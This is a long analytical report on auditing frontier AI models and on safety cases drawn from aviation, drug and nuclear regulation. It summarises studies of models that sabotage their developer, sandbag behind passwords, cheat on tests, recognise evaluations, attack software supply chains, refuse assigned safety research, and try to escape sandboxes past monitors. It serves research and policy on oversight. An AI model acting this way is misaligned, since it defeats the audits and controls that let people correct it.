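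Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, had mixed results. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, in eight when it could also see a list of the concepts active inside the model, and in 14 with a tool that described the internal activity in plain language. However, two tools that only prompted the model led to success in 15. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points for models with the stronger training against confessing.

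One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the auditor asked general questions about coding instead of following it up and missed the behaviour.

### Catching a saboteur before release

Anthropic audits new Claude models before release, partly because it uses existing models to write research code and assess their successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of this audit on five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were harmless. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who also audits Anthropic's real releases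 had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97 per cent sure about the saboteurs and thought each harmless model less than 50 per cent likely to be one.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost in summaries and averages covering thousands of conversations. The researcher found the examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A regulator who received only the summary would probably have approved two saboteurs, so a conditional policy should give regulators access to the transcripts.

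The saboteurs did not try to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". But the harmless models behaved more erratically than the ones Anthropic releases, which made the comparison harder. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as a released one. The experiment suggests only that this audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was sabotaging the company openly.

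### Models that hide what they can do

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability. This argument fails if the model is sandbagging (concealing what it can do). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two other organisations, and their red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

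The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. They then spent another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. The experiment cannot provide a reliable detection rate because it used so few models and only one team of auditors.

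The same study found a promising remedy. The auditors restored a sandbagging model's full performance every time by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. The training sometimes improved the harmless models' scores too, so it could not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do could use the score after this training, whatever the reason for the improvement.

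Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for now but warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Their tests also had clear correct answers. The method would be harder to use on a task that no person knows how to do, because somebody has to supply the correct example.

### When a model recognises the test

Auditors assume that a model behaves the same way during an audit as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, weakens this assumption. For example, a model might delete records of its activity on a real company's computers but leave them alone when it recognises that the company is simulated. Auditors would then learn nothing about its behaviour at a real company from three million clean trials in the simulation.

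Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can count how often that reasoning mentions being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives a rate of 20.6 per cent for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The summary of his talk contrasts this with 1 to 2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. But the rate depends heavily on the test. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and in some of its other tests the same Claude model mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs.

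More recent figures are mixed. Apollo found comments about being tested in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. A model can recognise a test without saying so, so these figures are minimums for how often the models recognised tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as the likelier test about 76 per cent of the time and the strongest about 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's earlier ones. Li and colleagues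 treat these results as an upper limit on how well models would spot tests unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether models behave differently when they notice a test.

Other experiments suggest that some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo found covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that this awareness has already affected the results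 of alignment tests.

Any of this can happen without developers intending it. OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about grading and oversight as the company trained them to be more capable.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model may misbehave when it recognises a scenario as fictional and expects no real consequences. Testers can make their tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model write a new one. But no real conversations exist about situations that have not arisen yet, including most of the catastrophic ones.

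Testers could also look inside the model. Researchers have found signs of evaluation awareness in models' internal activity and have changed how models behave by altering that activity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to test for loss of control. Evaluators can get this access to the leading commercial models only if the companies agree.

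### How much depends on the scoring

Even when a model's behaviour in a test is clear, evaluators have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating (roughly, getting the marks without doing the task as intended) than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026).

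R&D World reports three estimates, which differ only in how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The upper end of that range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If a treaty prohibited models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. The usual rule is sensible for measuring what a model can do without cheating, but a regulator worried about loss of control might care more about the cheating than the score. Other models have cheated too. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capabilities.

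The result of the safeguard trial in Finke's paper also depended on how the developer defined failure. No paid tester got harmful output on all ten test cases, but Finke notes that testers got it on many individual cases. If the developer had counted any harmful answer as a failure, the system would have failed before the public challenge began. Models also receive more scrutiny in public use than the system did in its 3,000 hours of paid testing.

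Results also depend on the setting. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. But in OpenAI's tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

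Both findings may be correct. Astra could be safer at office work and more dangerous on a hacking task, in which case a single ranking of the two models would be misleading. The British result is good evidence that Astra can behave this way without permission, but it does not show how often Astra would do so in public use, where people give it different tasks.

### AI systems that do safety research

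Experiments can also test whether researchers can repair a fault they have found. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems did most of this work for ten faults, including deception, seeking power and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, sharing their results as they went.

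The study scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the test scores for each fault with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closed 50 per cent of the gap on one test and 2 per cent on another, the ordinary average would be 26 per cent, but the geometric mean would be only 10 per cent. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

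For all ten faults, the best method improved the model's score on a separate test that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the AI, because each person had at most eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts.

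In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The result is a promising sign that a weaker model can help make a stronger one safer, at least for faults researchers can already measure.

The methods reduced the faults without eliminating them. In comparison runs on the tendency to agree with users, the complete system closed less than 30 per cent of the gap. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by systems that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The monitor detected no cheating in the methods that the researchers reported, but the systems were not trying hard to avoid detection. The larger difficulty is that an automated researcher needs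 a test to improve against, and no such test exists for faults that people have not yet thought of.

Research without such clear tests is much harder to check. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert playing a misaligned AI researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions that aimed to reach a false conclusion. Then 25 auditors examined the records with AI assistance and had 90 minutes for each. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified what the saboteur had done in only 17 per cent of cases.

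The best AI auditors scored somewhat higher on the same comparison, at 73 to 74 per cent, but the sample was too small to establish the size of their advantage. The study had only one saboteur, who knew the honest result in advance, which a real AI system might not. Still, it shows a possible weakness in any safety case that relies on research done by AI, because reviewers could read the whole record and miss the sabotage.

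False alarms would be a further problem if sabotage were rare. At one level of suspicion, the auditors caught 51 per cent of sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of honest ones. If a company ran 10,000 projects and 100 were sabotaged, the auditors would flag 51 sabotaged projects and 3,069 honest ones, so only about one in 61 flagged projects would be sabotaged.

### What a clean audit is worth

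One confirmed example is enough to show that a fault exists. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often the auditors would have found a fault if there had been one. Suppose that a regulator starts by giving a new model a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, and that the auditors never raise false alarms. If they catch a fraction d of real faults, the chance that the model has one after a clean audit is

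0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − d)).

| Share of real faults the audit catches | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22 per cent, as with AuditBench's hardest models | 8.0 per cent |
| 58 per cent, as with AuditBench's best tool | 4.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

An audit as weak as the one in the first row should barely affect the regulator's judgment. Repeating it would help only if each audit had an independent chance of finding the fault, but auditors who use the same methods may keep missing the same faults.

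Careful evaluators limit what they conclude from tests that find no failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found "no confirmed instances" of sabotage when four frontier models worked on safety research. But two of the models often refused the work, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done if it had accepted. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

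Experiments can support narrow negative claims, such as that a model did not sabotage one kind of project under stated conditions. To support broader ones, a conditional policy could require auditors to show what share of planted faults they catch before a regulator accepts a clean report from them. This would expose weak audits, and the blind studies show that it is practical. However, the catch rate would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the regulator would still have to judge whether a new model's faults are likely to be similar.

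## Safety cases and approval rules in other industries

A regulator deciding whether an AI developer may continue will rarely have one decisive piece of evidence. She might have a proof about a small component, a count of test failures, and an audit that found no problems. Other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, and their regulators have long experience deciding whether to allow products that could kill people.

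### What goes into a safety case

A safety case covers only a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition that refers to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for testing a model on isolated computers would therefore not cover its release to the public.

The writers start with a top claim and break it down into sub-claims. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. The writers then record what engineers call defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence is accurate.

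A safety case can easily omit the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A low score on a hacking test supports this claim only if the test resembles real attacks and the model performed to the best of its ability. The safety case should give reasons to believe both.

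As an example, suppose that a company is partway through training a model with reinforcement learning and wants to continue for another two weeks. The model practises inside a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from the internet. The company's top claim is that if the model tries to break out during those two weeks, the company will stop it in time. This requires three sub-claims to be true:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Confidence |
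|---|---|---|---|
| The logs capture everything the model does | Engineers compared the logs with separate network records for 1,000 tasks | A new tool might bypass the logs | 98 per cent |
| The monitor recognises any attempt to break out | It caught 95 of 100 attempts that testers planted | The model may use methods the testers never thought of | 70 per cent |
| The run stops before the attempt succeeds | An automatic pause worked in all of 200 drills | The pause might fail when the network is busy | 97 per cent |

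The monitor caught 95 per cent of the planted attempts, but the reviewers are only 70 per cent confident in it. They are not sure that real attempts will resemble planted ones, which is the argument for the second sub-claim.

Because the top claim needs all three sub-claims, confidence in it cannot exceed 70 per cent. If the sub-claims are independent, it is

0.98 × 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 0.67.

It cannot fall below 65 per cent either, because the three chances of being wrong add up to 35 per cent. Perfecting the logs and the pause could raise it only to 70 per cent, so the engineers should work instead on the monitor or on finding out whether the planted attempts are realistic.

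*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends this use of probability. Safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, so the decision-maker has to guess how much confidence each one deserves. Developers can use probabilities to see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. But the probabilities are judgements, and another reviewer might put the monitor at 50 per cent.

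A second layer of protection would help more than further work on the logs. Suppose the company is also 90 per cent confident that the sandbox has no way out. The model could then escape only if both the sandbox and the monitoring system failed. If their failures were independent, the chance of containing the model would be about 97 per cent. But a model clever enough to escape the sandbox might also fool the monitor. If the monitoring always failed when the sandbox did, the chance would be only 90 per cent. The safety case also needs an argument that the layers would not fail together.

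A safety case can also go out of date. After a week of training, the model might be better at hacking than it was when the testers planted their attempts. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers in other industries start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until the system is retired.

### How regulators approve drugs, aircraft and reactors

Drugs, airliners and nuclear power stations are already subject to something like a conditional development policy. Nobody may sell a new drug, carry passengers in a new type of airliner or run a reactor until a regulator approves, and the regulator withholds approval if the evidence is inconclusive.

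| | Drugs (United States) | Airliners (United States) | Nuclear power (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof | The company that wants to sell the drug | The manufacturer | The operator |
| Main evidence | Laboratory and animal studies, then controlled trials in people | Engineering analysis, ground and flight tests, records of how the software was written | A safety case covering the design, possible faults and operation |
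| Residual risk | Acceptable if the benefits to patients outweigh it | Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable | As low as reasonably practicable |
| After approval | Reports of side effects, further studies, new warnings or withdrawal | Accident investigations, compulsory repairs, grounding | Regular inspections and a full review every ten years |

An American drug company needs permission to test a new drug on people, well before it can sell the drug. It must send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before the first trial begins. The first trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, and the last may involve several thousand patients. In late trials, researchers typically assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so that any difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

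The FDA has no single limit on acceptable harm, and may approve a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill. Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial developed liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 10,000 cases if ten million people took the drug. The FDA therefore requires companies to keep reporting serious side effects after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

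An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets published rules. Engineers fire birds into engines and load wings well beyond anything they should experience in flight. But Feakins and colleagues point out that such tests are only part of the argument. Aircraft are safe mainly because engineers' decisions throughout the design reduced the chance of an accident. This matters most for software, because nobody can test it for long enough to show that it meets aviation's safety target. Regulators therefore also examine how the developers specified, wrote and reviewed it.

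Requiring a manufacturer to prove that its product is safe gives less protection when the manufacturer also checks much of the proof, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down if a single sensor was faulty, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American authorities did not let it carry passengers again for 20 months.

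A British nuclear operator needs a licence before it can build, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can hold the project at later points, such as before the operator first loads fuel into the reactor. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. American law instead requires the regulator to have "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. This is close to the "reasonable degree of assurance" in ControlAI's draft bill, though the American test applies to a particular plant.

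None of these regulators requires zero risk, since no drug, aircraft or reactor could meet that standard. They differ in whether benefits can justify risk. An FDA-style regulator for AI might approve a dangerous system because it could cure diseases. An aviation-style regulator would not, just as aviation regulators would not approve a badly designed airliner because passengers need the route. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is closer to the aviation approach, because its safety condition makes no allowance for benefits. The FDA's approach would be harder to justify for AI than for drugs, because a patient who takes a risky drug is usually the person it might help, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could harm people who never agreed to use it.

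### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, finished the previous year, was meant to find dangers of this kind.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The actual safety case described a fuel leak near the duct as improbable. BAE Systems, the contractor that wrote most of it, presented its work as complete when about 40 per cent of the hazards were open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. The Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser,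 accepted the work.

Haddon-Cave blamed this largely on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, since the aircraft had changed. During the Falklands War in 1982, engineers had added equipment for refuelling in the air, and nobody had properly examined how it might interact with the hot duct. The safety case was meant to identify dangers, but it mostly documented its writers' existing belief that the aircraft was safe.

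Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for dangers. Clymer and colleagues later proposed that assessors of an AI system review a risk case alongside its safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They are probably right about the history, but a second team paid to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would have had a good chance of noticing the open hazards.

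Safety engineers call this kind of failure "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. An AI company that has set a release date and invested heavily in a model would face similar pressure.

### How the method reached AI

Clymer et al. and Wasil et al. applied these ideas to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer et al., describes four kinds of argument a developer might make that a system is safe. The simplest is that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer could argue that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. If the system is too advanced for people to judge, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

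Wasil's paper, *Affirmative safety*, describes the evidence a developer could offer about a model's behaviour, inner workings and training. The developer would also have to show that it had good security, a good safety culture and emergency plans. A company with an excellent audit could therefore still fail if its model were easy to steal.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. They consider a system safe enough if its risk is not unacceptable, a standard much closer to those in other industries than to proof of safety.

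UK AISI started a research programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, focusing on loss of control. It distinguishes a safety case from a company's general safety policy, which sets conditions for all the company's models. UK AISI suggests that a safety case could show whether a particular system meets those conditions. If something later went wrong, a response team could consult the case to decide whether the safeguards were still sufficient.

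It is getting harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases describe a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately hide this ability in tests. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, which is about models that secretly pursue their own aims, proposes arguing instead that the developer's controls would hold even if a model tried to subvert them. It adds that nobody could yet use the way a model was trained to argue that it was unlikely to scheme.

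Apollo Research is now examining a claim of that sort at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors, partly to complement its own safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke it to do so
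- it has not tried to do so during internal use
- its reasoning would reveal an attempt

These could serve as sub-claims in a safety case, but their usefulness depends on the top claim. The second and third concern what the model has done so far, so they would provide little evidence about a more capable version produced two weeks later. The fourth is closer to what the monitor in the earlier example needs.

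Apollo has six people working on this for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect what readers can judge for themselves.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but missed much of the method. In their view, the typical AI safety case relies on tests that found nothing wrong to show that a model is safe to release, and gives too little attention to earlier decisions. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could change what a model learns in its early training, and a developer considering a new design could first ask whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object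 to writing a separate case for each stage of training, since the stages affect one another.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection, arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about hazards throughout development, and that his criticism applies to paper safety. Their reply describes how a safety case should work, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had an established method available. Greenblatt's worry is reasonable if companies write the case after deciding to go ahead.

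### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after a swarm of its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

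The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the practical safeguards that many of the guidelines concern. People and AI agents would check the training tasks so that a model earns no reward for cheating. Models taken from earlier points in frontier training runs would try to break the sandbox. Records of agents' actions would go into storage that nobody could edit. A monitor would watch for dangerous actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run. Developers would also track whether a model recognised tests, and set thresholds beyond which work could not continue.

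According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also include written dissents explaining how a run could go wrong and an account of the remaining risks. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve. This process would give a worried researcher a formal way to challenge the case before a run continued, something the Nimrod's safety case badly needed. But all three approvers work for the company that wants to continue, and Mowshowitz would like the board and some technical staff to have a veto too.

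Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This is sensible because attempts can reveal a dangerous tendency before it causes harm. In the training-run example, ten blocked escape attempts should make the company less confident about the next two weeks, even though its top claim was true every time.

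He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. They also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still be unsafe for staff or the public to use.

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. A board committee of the foundation that controls the company may oversee these decisions. These stages resemble those of nuclear licensing, but a nuclear operator's own board cannot grant the licence.

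Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed something similar for other companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability level. At the first level, they would have to focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

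The proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, but it leaves open who would enforce it. It would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A regulator would need companies to measure perplexity the same way, just as an aviation regulator enforcing a weight limit would need manufacturers to measure weight the same way.

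### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a well-written safety case can fail if the person who approves it does not understand it. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker record each gap in her understanding and whether her decision depends on it. In the example of the training run, an executive might not know how the engineers compared the logs, and could reasonably take their word for it. But if she did not understand why anyone expected real escape attempts to resemble planted ones, she would have to find out, justify relying on someone else, or refuse to approve the run.

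The proposal also includes questions to detect what Barrett and colleagues call pathological coherence, where a case looks consistent only because its authors left out inconvenient facts. A reviewer would ask, for example, whether they had played down disagreements among experts, or whether the case worked only because they had defined the system too narrowly. The questions are meant to uncover such failings before an accident, whereas the Nimrod review found them afterwards.

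In one trial, the fictional company RobotCorp wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write code for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. RobotCorp's team hoped to reuse it but found that it applied only inside Google, under Google's own oversight. An earlier review had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million.

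The team therefore narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product development staff and added safeguards. They still could not justify using it, so they changed the question again and asked whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence. They also compared their case with British government advice on dishonest employees and noticed dangers they had missed, such as an AI influencing the staff supervising it.

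The exercise is encouraging because it led the researchers to change the plan rather than justify the original one. But they were playing the roles of RobotCorp's staff, and nobody was losing money while they deliberated. They also leave open how a chief executive can justify relying on a technical director who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. In a large AI company, everyone in that chain could trust the next person without anyone understanding the whole argument.

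A more fundamental difficulty may arise if AI systems become much more intelligent than people. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. No decision-maker could pass a test of understanding for such a system, so a policy that required passing one would keep it prohibited.

### How well the comparison holds

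Regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors know a great deal about how these technologies fail, assess designs that stay mostly the same, and do not work for the companies they regulate. Frontier AI has only a short record of failures, its developers change their models constantly, and the people who approve training runs usually work for the developer. An AI safety case with the same structure as an aircraft's would therefore deserve less confidence.

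Supporters of regulation can reply that other industries also started without these advantages. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* points out that aircraft were crossing borders before the current international rules existed. The Paris Convention set some of the first rules in 1919, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that now sets global standards, dates from 1947. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, thinks AI could make the same progress much faster because people already know what a mature system looks like.

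The history supports this reply, but it also shows that these industries gained experience from disasters. In 1937, an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required drug companies to show that their drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs work. Britain created its nuclear inspectorate after a reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957.

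Early approval did not always protect people either. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with official approval. In 1954, two Comets broke up in flight because of metal fatigue, killing 56 people. The manufacturer had tested a cabin section for fatigue, but an earlier test had overloaded that section and accidentally made it last longer. Investigators found the cause by repeatedly pressurising a complete fuselage in a water tank until it failed, and other manufacturers learned from the result.

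AI regulators could learn in the same way from failures that people survive, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and from attempts that safeguards stop. Hassan Shahidi, head of the US non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, recommends investigating AI accidents as aviation does, to prevent the next one instead of assigning blame. Because aviation learned through accidents, he also urges governments to build the safety system for AI before a catastrophe happens. This matters most for a loss of control that nobody would survive, because the first safety case for a system that could cause one would have to be right.

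Governments could fix some of the other differences by law. They could create an independent regulator and require a new approval whenever a developer significantly changed a model, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. This would slow companies considerably, since some now revise their models every few weeks. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks new rules would not be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to adopt the culture of nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several independent protections against human error. He also wants a new science of controlling autonomous AI, which the nuclear industry cannot supply.

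## What happened when AI companies set their own conditions

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether their systems are safe enough, under conditions they wrote, whereas regulators make that decision for drugs and airliners. The companies published most of these conditions between 2023 and 2025, and several incidents tested them in 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. It borrowed the idea from American biosafety rules, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI safety levels and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of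 catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

Each level required safeguards for storing a model and for releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to put the required safeguards in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

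Anthropic's promise was an if-then commitment, but it could have become much stricter at the higher levels. The company wrote that these levels might require affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was "generally not possible today". It had therefore promised to stop, if necessary, until researchers found a way to produce that evidence.

Anthropic also left the hardest conditions for later. It would define level 4 before training any level 3 model, and level 5 before training any level 4 model. This was sensible, because rules for systems that nobody has built are likely to be wrong. But it also meant that Anthropic would write each new condition shortly before needing it, when the company had a strong commercial interest in what the condition required.

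Anthropic itself ran the tests and judged the results, and it could revise the policy. Even so, in May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed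 the commitment to halt dangerous models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reads like a conditional development policy, covering development as well as release. But each company chooses its own risk thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its own models have crossed them. It must explain how outsiders are involved in this process, "if at all". One company could decide that a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to an epidemic was intolerable, while another set its limit at 1 in 10,000, and both would be meeting the commitments.

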